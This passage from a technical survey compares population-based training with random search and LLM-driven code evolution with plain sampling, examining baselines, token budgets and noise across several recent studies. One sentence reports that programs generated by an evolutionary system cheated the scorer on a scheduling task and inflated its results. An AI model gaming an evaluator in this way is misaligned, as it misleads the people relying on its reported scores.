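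Jaderberg and colleagues also report that learning-rate decay emerged on its own. The perturbation rule may have contributed to this. Multiplying by 1.2 and by 0.8 equally often lowers a setting by about 2% per change, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. After 100 changes, a typical setting would be 13% of its starting value even if the scores had no influence.

### Falling behind over a billion steps

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared population-based training with random search over much longer training. The experiments used Brax, a physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to move. Each search trained 32 agents with PPO and tuned two hyperparameters: the learning rate and the entropy cost, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. Random search drew both at the start and kept them fixed. Standard population-based training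 (PBT in the table) replaced the bottom quarter of agents with altered copies of the top quarter every million steps.

The table gives the score of the best of the 32 agents, averaged over the middle half of seven repeated searches. MF-PBT, the paper's own method, copies at several different intervals.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps |
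|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, standard PBT was ahead of random search on Walker2D and Hopper, behind on Humanoid and about level on the other two tasks. After a billion steps, it trailed random search on four of the five tasks, by 7% to 45%, and was 1% ahead on Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT hardly improved during the last 950 million steps, while random search doubled its score.

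Selection bias is unlikely to explain PBT's loss. Taking the highest of 32 noisy scores inflates the result most when the agents are similar, and PBT's copying makes them similar, so any bias probably favours PBT. Each score is also averaged over 512 episodes, which leaves little noise.

### Two kinds of collapse

Doulazmi and colleagues attribute the defeat to greediness, meaning that the method selects agents for their current scores rather than the scores they could reach later. They describe two ways this goes wrong.

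Hyperparameter collapse happens when selection drives settings such as the learning rate down too early. Lowering the rate usually gives an immediate gain, because the agent fine-tunes what it can already do. Agents with higher rates lose the next comparison and copy the lower rate, although they might have found something better with more time. On Humanoid, one PBT run stopped improving after 340 million steps. The task has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent has to get much worse before it can learn to use both. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) had already noted that good hand-tuned schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training.

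Choosing new settings more cleverly does not remove this problem. PB2 replaces the random changes with a statistical model of which settings work, but in Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments it also fell behind random search over time. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) explains why. Such variants are guaranteed only to approach the results of the greedy schedule, although earlier work had claimed that they approach those of the best schedule.

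Diversity collapse happens when the agents become too similar to explore different solutions, whatever their hyperparameters. Copying can cause this quickly. If each round replaces eight of the 32 agents and one agent's descendants always rank highest, their number grows to about 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32 over six rounds. Even if the scores were pure noise, all 32 agents would share one ancestor after roughly 80 rounds, and a billion-step run has 1,000 rounds. Agents with a common ancestor can still diverge as they train, but they start from the same solution and may all get stuck in the same strong local optimum.

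### Gains without any tuning

To study copying alone, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same default hyperparameters and never changed them. In each round, the worst agents copied the weights of the best. The control was 32 independent runs with the same settings.

Copying weights between agents beat the independent runs on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Training by trial and error depends heavily on luck, and copying passes one agent's lucky discovery to the others. On other tasks, copying could do worse than the independent runs. Because the hyperparameters were fixed, the cause must be diversity collapse. MF-PBT's more cautious copying greatly improved performance, again with no hyperparameter tuning.

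On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, performance fell when standard PBT also tuned the hyperparameters. Doulazmi and colleagues see this as hyperparameter collapse. However, the tuned populations began with random settings and the untuned ones with defaults, so some of the difference may come from the initial settings.

These results show that a population can beat a single run or a random search for reasons other than its tuned hyperparameters, although people often assume the hyperparameters are the reason.

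### The interval between copies

Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* that random search is population-based training with an infinite interval between rounds. The interval therefore works like the copying probability in imitative search on NK landscapes, where a probability of zero makes the search independent.

Doulazmi and colleagues ran standard PBT with copying intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. PBT's losses in the table are therefore evidence only against copying every million steps over long training.

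But nobody knows the best interval in advance, and trying four intervals takes four populations of 32 agents. With the same total budget, random search would have 128 agents. MF-PBT avoids the choice by splitting its 32 agents into four groups, one for each interval. A fast group can copy both weights and hyperparameters from a slower one, but a slow group takes only weights from a faster one, which protects it from settings that look good only in the short term. MF-PBT beat random search on all five tasks after a billion steps, by 6% to 36%. Its developers chose the number of agents and the spread of intervals after trials on some of the same tasks, and the comparison doesn't count that tuning.

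Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, found the same sensitivity with populations of eight. Existing variants did best on Humanoid with intervals of 10% or 33% of the training budget, and on Hopper with 1% or 3.3%. Their own method starts with a short interval and doubles it each time progress stalls. Over eight tasks with eight repeats each, it beat random search by a statistically significant margin. Each method had a budget of eight full training runs.

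### Eight language models trained together

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply population-based training to reinforcement learning in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic check decides the reward. They test it on puzzles (Enigmata), a mix of mathematics, science and programming questions (Nemotron), personal-assistant tasks (Gaia2) and tasks that require writing code to operate apps (AppWorld).

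Their method, PBPT, trains eight copies of a model, called learners. After each validation test, only the two lowest-scoring learners may change. A learner that trails the best one by a wide margin copies the weights of a strong learner, picks each setting at random from its own or the strong learner's, and alters some of them. One that trails by less keeps its weights and only alters its settings. The weights and settings can also come from an earlier checkpoint, so the population can return to a point before training went wrong.

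The control was eight independent runs with a closely matched compute budget of 2,112 GPU-hours per group on three of the benchmarks and 2,880 on Gaia2, although the independent runs on Enigmata also used some computing time for extra tests. All eight runs shared one hand-tuned configuration and differed only in their random seeds, so they were not a random search over settings. Beating them shows that linking the runs is better than repeating that configuration, but it does not show that PBPT finds better settings than random search would.

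The paper's appendix adds a group that samples settings at random. It starts from the same configurations as PBPT, three hand-tuned and five with random alterations, and then trains each learner independently. The table gives test scores in percent over the last fifth of training. "Best" is the learner with the highest validation score, which a developer would keep.

| Test set | Same settings, average | Same settings, best | Sampled settings, average | Sampled settings, best | PBPT, average | PBPT, best |
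|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 78.5 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 68.4 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

PBPT had the highest average on every test set and in the curves for Gaia2. But a developer who trains eight models keeps one, so the average includes failed runs that nobody would use. PBPT's best learner beat the best from the two independent groups by 0.1 points on Enigmata, 2.0 on Nemotron and 8.4 on the normal AppWorld tasks, but trailed by 4.1 on the challenge tasks. When Xu and colleagues repeated PBPT on Nemotron with a new seed, its best learner scored 60.1, about the same as the best learner with sampled settings.

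However, the best-learner figures are noisy. AppWorld has only 55 validation tasks, and the sampled learner that did best on them scored below its group's average on both test sets. Choosing the wrong learner matters less in a PBPT population because its members are so similar, a practical advantage that the best-learner column only partly reflects.

With a larger model on Nemotron, the eight independent runs averaged 55.0 with a standard deviation of 3.4, and the eight PBPT learners averaged 63.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. PBPT's lead is 8.8 points between the averages and 4.7 between the best learners, which scored 64.1 and 59.4. If the scores of independent runs are normally distributed, it would take about 165 runs, some 20 times the budget, for the best score to reach 64.1 on average. An estimate from eight runs is very rough, but the gain looks too large for a few more seeds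 to match.

The sampled group is a narrow random search. Each altered learner had a 20% chance of changing each setting, and most numerical settings could change by a factor of at most 1.5. A learning rate that began at 0.00005 could therefore only change to a value between about 0.000033 and 0.000075, while PBPT could move it anywhere between 0.00000001 and 0.001 over time. Sampling from that whole range would be too wide a search to be fair, since only 19% of log-uniform draws would land within a factor of three of the hand-tuned value. A stronger control would sample from the range that an expert considers plausible. No group in the study does this or follows a random schedule.

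### Which part of the method helps

On Enigmata with hand-tuned settings, copying without mutation averaged 77.7% and the full method averaged 77.6%, so mutation added nothing measurable. On Nemotron, mutation without copying averaged 52.2%, compared with 49.3% for the independent runs and 60.6% for the full method, and its best learner was only 0.2 points ahead of the best independent one. Copying clearly matters on Nemotron, but Xu and colleagues did not test copying alone there, so how much mutation adds to it is unknown.

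PBPT also has an advantage that does not come from training, because it can change the temperature (how random a model's answers are) at test time and the independent runs with identical settings cannot. With the temperature fixed on Nemotron, PBPT's average fell to 58.6% and its best learner to 59.4%. Both are above the runs with identical settings, but the best learner is slightly below the best run with sampled settings.

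Xu and colleagues also started both groups on Enigmata from poor settings, with twice the learning rate, much looser limits on each update and smaller batches. The independent runs improved at first and then collapsed.

| Method on Enigmata | Average from tuned settings | Average from poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Full PBPT | 77.6 | 76.4 |

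Copying closed 29 points of the 35-point gap between the independent runs and full PBPT, and mutation closed the other six. The comparison still overstates what the population achieves. A developer who saw the independent runs collapse would go back to their best saved checkpoints, but the table's scores cover only the last fifth of training. The eight independent runs also shared the same bad configuration, which makes them a very weak search. If one in five plausible random configurations avoided the collapse, eight random draws would have an 83% chance of including at least one that did. This test did not include the appendix's sampled group.

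### Baselines for a training population

A claim that population-based training finds better settings needs four controls with the same number of networks and the same training time.

| Baseline | How to run it | What a gap to the full method shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed settings | Draw settings as for the first population and train each network to the end | The value of feedback and changing settings together |
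| Random schedules | Change the settings during training without looking at the scores | The value of feedback beyond changing settings |
| Copying without mutation | Keep one fixed configuration and copy only weights | The value of tuning beyond copying |
| Mutation without copying | Alter the settings of weak networks but let them keep their own weights | The value of copying beyond tuning |

Independent runs that share one configuration, like those of Xu and colleagues, are the natural baseline for copying without mutation. Each independent run should also save its best checkpoint, since restoring it takes almost no compute and can undo a collapse in performance.

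Random schedules are the control that studies most often leave out. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why they matter. Its language-model agent inspects a training run and chooses the next settings. The paper compares this system with random search over fixed settings and with two multi-stage schedules that were not adapted to the task. On WildSci, a science benchmark, random search scored 55.8%, the two schedules 58.3% and 58.4%, and the adaptive system 58.5%, so nearly all of the system's advantage over random search there came from having several stages. On a chemistry benchmark, one of the schedules beat the adaptive system by 41.3% to 40.5%, but that schedule was not random, because the system had found it on a music task. On a third task, the adaptive system won by about five points.

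The learning rate in a random schedule can drift too far if it changes too often. If each network multiplied its rate by 0.8 or 1.25 every million steps for a billion steps, the rate would typically drift by a factor of more than 1,000. With 20 changes, the typical drift is a factor of 2.7, which leaves most schedules usable. Another option is to sample from a family of schedules that people already use. In a 2026 study, Chebykin and colleagues gave random search extra settings that define a learning rate which falls and restarts. Their population method still beat random search, but the extra settings may also have made good draws rarer, and the budget allowed only eight full runs.

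Another test is to train new learners from the start with the population's final settings. Xu and colleagues did this with eight learners, using the typical final settings on Nemotron. The new learners did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT. Jaderberg and colleagues found a similar shortfall on DeepMind Lab. Neither result rules out a good fixed configuration, because settings that suit the end of training may not suit the beginning. To test whether a discovered schedule is valuable in itself, researchers can replay all of it on new networks with new seeds and no copying.

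Repeats have to be counted by population, not by network, because learners that copy each other are not independent. Eight such learners are one observation, however closely their scores agree. Xu and colleagues ran the full method once per benchmark, apart from the repeat on Nemotron. At 2,112 GPU-hours per group, one run of PBPT and the four controls would take 10,560 GPU-hours, and three repeats would take 31,680. Given that much compute, it is sensible to run all the controls first on a small model or a task that needs little compute.

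### Is it the same trap as on NK landscapes?

The collapse on Brax resembles the trapping of imitators on NK landscapes, where copies of a leader keep drawing the group back to a local maximum. Frequent copying is harmful in both cases, and limiting how fast a solution spreads helps. MF-PBT's slow groups do this, much as fewer links did among Fontanari's searchers.

Findings on group size are less consistent. Small groups did best on rugged NK landscapes, but Jaderberg and colleagues saw worse and less reliable results with ten or fewer networks and found 20 to 40 sufficient. On Humanoid, standard PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, as the NK results would suggest, but on Hopper it did much better with 80. On Enigmata, 16 PBPT learners reached a higher best score than eight, although with twice the computing power.

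The traps also work differently. An NK searcher moves only by flipping or copying bits, while a network in a population keeps learning between rounds and may leave a local optimum without help. The local optimum on Humanoid is a way of running stored in the weights, not a combination of hyperparameters. Hyperparameter collapse has no counterpart on an NK landscape, where a string's score never changes, whereas in training a low learning rate can score well now and badly later.

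None of these studies measured or varied the ruggedness of its tasks, so the link between ruggedness and collapse in population-based training remains untested. One test would keep the hyperparameters fixed and compare copying with independent runs on tasks that differ in how many poor solutions trap a single agent. If the NK explanation carries over, copying should lose to independent runs more often as these traps become more common, and copying less frequently should narrow the gap.

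## Judging evolutionary search with language models against plain sampling

Population-based training randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, while systems that evolve program code use a language model to generate variations. Such a model can often write a decent program from the task description alone, so blind sampling from it is a much stronger baseline than drawing random strings of bits.

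### The evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind, and ShinkaEvolve, an open one, both work roughly like this:

1. People write a task description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores any program.
2. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, usually favouring high scores or variety.
3. A language model reads the parent, often with a few other archived programs and their results, and writes a changed version.
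4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program joins the archive, and the system returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Systems differ mainly in what they add to this loop. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve adds a special way of sampling parents, a filter that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones, and a rule for dividing the work among several language models.

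The programs are often search methods themselves. One standard task is to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. A program can write down a packing directly, or it can spend several minutes adjusting positions and keeping whatever improves the total. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a mode in which AlphaEvolve evolves "improver" functions, which don't have to start from scratch each time. A sampler that draws such programs independently doesn't use earlier scores to choose programs, but each program may use thousands of scores while it runs.

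### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni and colleagues test two much simpler methods. In one, independent sampling, they send Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt up to 2,000 times, run every program it writes and keep the best. This is blind search with a language model as the proposal distribution.

Sequential sampling begins with 20 independent programs. The prompt for each program in later generations also includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with the bounds they reached. After ten generations the method starts over, and six such trials produce 1,200 programs.

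Sequential sampling is as likely to put a poor program in the prompt as a good one, so it does not select by score. The model still sees the three programs' bounds and can build on the best program. Any advantage over independent sampling could come from seeing the bounds or simply from seeing working code. A version that showed the code without the bounds would separate these two explanations.

### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

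The first test uses nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs a mathematical object, such as a packing or a set of numbers, and the evaluator calculates the bound the object gives. ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines each had $20 of language-model calls per problem and prompts with as little expert knowledge as possible. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much higher.

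| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
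| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.38093 | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
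| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four and lost on three. Sequential sampling therefore did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, but independent sampling, the blind baseline, did somewhat worse.

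The counts also don't show the size of each difference. Sequential sampling lost on circle packing by 0.00008 but won by 36 spheres on the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one.

*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems. In the 2026 version of the work, independent sampling did so on four. That version used prompts with minimal expert knowledge. It also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, because ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults. These changes may explain much of the difference.

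### What one run per bound can show

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, since running it and both baselines costs more than $70 per problem. To allow for luck on the baselines' side, Gideoni and colleagues generated more programs than $20 would buy. They then estimated the chance that a smaller budget would have matched ShinkaEvolve. If c of n independent programs reach its score, a budget of k programs includes at least one of them with probability

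1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For example, if only one of 2,000 programs reaches the score, a budget of 1,500 programs has a 75% chance of including it. By this measure sequential sampling generally outperformed ShinkaEvolve across budgets. However, the calculation treats ShinkaEvolve's single score as fixed, so it does not allow for a lucky or unlucky run on that side.

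Results on such problems can vary a lot between runs. Oved and colleagues logged 40 runs for three evolutionary systems on a Heilbronn problem. A single run scored about 0.030 on average, and the best of 40 scored between 0.034 and 0.035. ShinkaEvolve scored only 0.0009 below sequential sampling on its Heilbronn problem, so another run might have reversed their order.

AlphaEvolve beat both baselines on five of the nine problems. It beat the earlier record on all nine, while ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each did so on four and independent sampling on two. The gap was largest on the kissing number problem, where mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres and none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. Simple sampling can therefore match an open evolutionary system at $20, but the comparison does not show that sampling could have made AlphaEvolve's discoveries.

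### Hints in the prompt and a better formulation

Expert knowledge can enter through the starting program or the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues varied both for ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, with three runs per setting:

| Starting program | Expert hints in the prompt | Runs that reached 2.63598 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed layout of tiny circles | no | 3 of 3 |
| Circles arranged in rings | no | 1 of 3 |
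| Circles arranged in rings | yes | 3 of 3 |

The ring layout that ShinkaEvolve's developers supplied seems to have misled the search unless the hints corrected it. But each setting had only three runs. If four of the six ring runs were going to succeed with or without hints, all three runs with hints would be among those four one time in five by chance.

The same hints made both baselines worse. With them, independent sampling reached 2.626 instead of 2.632, and sequential sampling reached 2.621 instead of 2.63590. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Such advice may only distract a method that rarely makes those mistakes. A fair comparison therefore has to give both methods the same knowledge, but it can't simply copy one method's prompt to the other.

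Independent sampling did benefit from a different kind of help. In the workshop version, its prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any given set of centres. This reduces the problem from 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle, to the 52 coordinates. With 1,000 programs, independent sampling then found the same 2.63598 as ShinkaEvolve.

For the uncertainty inequality, changing the problem's formulation had a larger effect than changing the search. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform. For each, the evaluator finds the distance from zero beyond which its values are never negative. The product of the two distances cannot fall below some unknown constant, so every valid function gives an upper bound on that constant. In the usual formulation, a program builds the function from four fixed polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues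 allowed eight and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors.

With the new formulation and a budget of $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The new formulation, which experts had designed, gave an improvement about 20 times as large. In neural architecture search terms, the experts had improved the search space.

Gideoni and colleagues also made three other problems harder by restricting the search space. In circle packing, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all methods reached 2.514. In the other two problems, they limited step functions to ten steps. All methods then reached 0.3824 on Erdős' minimum overlap, while on the second autocorrelation inequality ShinkaEvolve reached 0.868 and the baselines 0.867. They conclude that the search space sets the performance ceiling and that the search pipeline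 matters less.

The choice of search method can matter more in large spaces than in small ones. Ten numbers are easy to optimise, so any competent method should reach the ceiling. In the unrestricted version of the second autocorrelation inequality, scores ranged from 0.8739 for independent sampling to 0.8955 for ShinkaEvolve, which came close to AlphaEvolve's 0.8962. However, that range comes from single runs.

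### Kaggle competitions

The second comparison uses ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction model. Each method had 24 hours per competition on one graphics processor. The competing method was AIDE, which grows a tree of drafts, fixes and improvements and expands the best program so far.

Programs for these tasks almost never ran on the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues let both baselines debug each program until it worked. The baselines therefore used error messages as feedback, but they still did not select parents by score.

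Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE on six of the ten competitions. The paper reports that independent sampling did so on three, but its own scores show only two, one of them by 0.0001. If sequential sampling and AIDE were equally good, sequential sampling would win at least six of ten about 38% of the time, so the result shows that the two performed about equally well.

Sequential sampling beat AIDE by 0.0003 in two competitions and lost one, on identifying who wrote horror stories, with an error of 0.403 against AIDE's 0.288. However, sequential sampling reached the silver-medal standard in five competitions and AIDE in three. Both reached the gold standard in two.

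### Do larger budgets favour evolution?

A $20 budget may be too small to show the advantage of evolution, which might appear only after an archive has had time to build up good programs and independent sampling has stopped improving. A much more expensive comparison in mathematics offers some evidence. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The agent's subagents shared a population of partial proofs, and it could call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover.

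Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent. Its subagents worked without sharing anything, but each revised its proof using error messages from Lean, a program that checks every step. The basic agent solved all nine. On two of the six problems whose costs the main paper compares, the elaborate agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent, and on the other four it cost roughly twice as much.

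This suggests that simple methods can also match elaborate ones at budgets above the $20 that Gideoni and colleagues allowed. But it doesn't support blind sampling, because the basic agent uses detailed feedback at every turn. The elaborate agent also did best on two hard problems, where we would expect it to have an advantage if the objection were right. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the agents only on problems the elaborate one had already solved, so nobody knows which would solve more of the other 344.

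The strength of the language model may matter as much as the budget. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that simple agents had not done well on competition problems when they planned the project, and they credit newer models for part of the improvement since then. Versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine problems.

### Equal numbers of programs, unequal costs

Most studies give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs, which hides differences in token use. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, and compared them with 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model, gpt-5-mini. An evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompts were longer, while an independent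 one used 4,000 to 6,000.

The table shows the range, across the three systems, of evolution's score divided by independent sampling's score. Oved and colleagues first removed programs that cheated the scorer. On transaction scheduling, this alone cut AdaEvolve's ratio at equal tokens from 5.06 to 1.02.

| Task | Cost of an evolved program, in independent programs | Ratio at equal numbers of programs | Ratio at equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling |
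|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.4% |
| Planning data transfers (Cloudcast) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.6% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.0% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models (PRISM) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search led plain sampling by at most 5% in 11 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and sampling was ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolutionary search still led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that matching token use largely removes the evolutionary advantage.

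However, a small percentage can be a large advantage. On circle packing, 4% separates a score of about 2.53 from the 2.63 that the best evolutionary runs reached, and AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by only 0.07%. Independent sampling gained nothing from the last doubling of its budget, so it might have needed vastly more programs to match evolution, if it could match it at all.

The comparison also ends before the evolutionary runs do, because the pool of independent programs covers only about a fifth of the tokens those runs used. Evolution was still improving at that point, so Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds. The result describes small budgets well but is weaker evidence about large ones.

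Revision seems to help on the Heilbronn problem in both studies. Gideoni and colleagues' sequential method scored 0.0365, against 0.0334 for independent sampling. On circle packing, by contrast, their independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632, much closer to the record than gpt-5-mini's samples did. Independent sampling can therefore be a strong or weak baseline on the same task, depending on the model and the prompt.

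*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer win for evolution. Its programs divide a mobile network's capacity among different kinds of traffic. Each configuration had ten runs of 64 programs with Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolutionary runs drew 16 initial programs and then made 12 rounds of four mutations. All three evolutionary variants kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. The study gave each method the same number of programs rather than the same number of tokens. This puts prompting alone at a disadvantage, but it had nearly stopped improving, so several times as many draws would probably have added little.

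### Refining one program at a time

ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants write the best approximate solution they can to a hard optimisation problem. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, ran several searches on all 40. Besides best-of-N (independent sampling), they tested a baseline missing from most such comparisons, called independent refinement. In this method, the model writes a program, revises it up to five times using its test results, and then starts afresh from the task description. This is the language-model counterpart of a hill climber with restarts.

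Every search had a budget of 600,000 Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens per contest, about $4, and ran three times. The comparison also included two other refinement methods, AIDE and the paper's own system, FlashEvolve, which usually starts new attempts from the best program so far. The table gives contest performance points for ALE-Bench and percentages of a reference score for 36 other optimisation problems (CO-Bench) and for ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff.

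| Search | Programs tested per contest | ALE-Bench | CO-Bench | Newer contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 | 84.8 | 75.2 |
| ShinkaEvolve (Xu and colleagues' port) | 27 | 1,402 | 85.4 | 62.1 |
| AIDE (reimplemented) | 47 | 1,429 | 87.6 | 75.1 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 | 87.4 | 73.2 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 | 89.4 | 77.2 |

On ALE-Bench, independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points and the ShinkaEvolve port by 158, so feedback clearly helped there, but the archive did not. Best-of-N and the port scored about the same, so comparing only those two would have hidden the benefit of feedback.

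Other archived programs fill almost half of each prompt in the port, but this token use only partly explains why the port scored lower than FlashEvolve. With twice the budget, the port tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve did at 600,000 tokens, and still finished 108 points behind it in an earlier batch of runs. The port also gained less from each program it tested.

FlashEvolve's own additions made no measurable difference either. It scored 18 points below independent refinement on ALE-Bench, well within the noise. In a separate test with five runs per search, searches that started from the best program scored 41 points higher than those that started from the task description, but the difference was not statistically significant.

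The evidence that refinement beats blind sampling is weaker outside ALE-Bench. On the newer contests, independent refinement scored two points below best-of-N, and FlashEvolve's leads over best-of-N on those contests and on CO-Bench were not statistically significant. Even on ALE-Bench, FlashEvolve led best-of-N by 260 points on the ten contests that Xu and colleagues had used to develop it, but by only 67 on the other 30. Xu and colleagues also wrote the port of ShinkaEvolve, and its developers might have got better results with it.

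Detailed feedback improved individual revisions. Independent refinement fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs at the next turn when given the error messages and the test results for each case, and 36% when given only the total score and the number of valid cases. Final scores were 13 to 42 points lower with less feedback, but three runs per search were too few to distinguish such differences from noise.

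ShinkaEvolve's published results on ALE-Bench need extra care to interpret because the runs started from programs that another agent had written. An independent sampler given only the task description would start at a large disadvantage.

### How much of the gain is tuning?

Programs contain numbers, such as a step size or a number of restarts, and part of the gain from evolutionary search may come from adjusting them. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 100-iteration runs across four evolutionary systems. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks, asked a language model to identify the adjustable numbers (typically six), and tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, using 24 evaluations per program.

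Tuning one intermediate program matched or beat the final best score of its run in 13 of the 15 cases compared. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations (on a different scale from the bounds above), and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886. On these tasks, a standard optimiser with 24 evaluations could therefore do most of what late evolution did.

Evolution had produced the intermediate programs, so this does not show that evolution was unnecessary. It may have found a good structure early and then tuned it inefficiently. The missing control is to tune the best of several independent samples with the same 24 evaluations. If that matched the evolutionary run on the same total budget, evolution would not be needed even to find the structure. Any comparison of code evolution with sampling could include this tuning on both sides, since it adds few evaluations.

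Two other measurements suggest that the evolutionary systems waste part of their budgets. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines added to programs were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, although some of these may be routine code that any program needs. The final best program was also typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most of the programs in a run were not ancestors of the best one.

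Breakthroughs also depend partly on luck, since the program that sets a new best score is often a good draw from a wide distribution. For each of 36 breakthroughs, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they typically reached only 76% of the original score.

### A claimed gain without a sampling baseline

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports large gains from evolving Python programs that carry out the rule:

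| Language model | Without evolution | With evolution | Cost per puzzle with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

Imbue compares its system only with the base models and does not report a sampling baseline at the same cost. The gains combine the effects of more attempts, answers written as programs that can be checked, and evolution.

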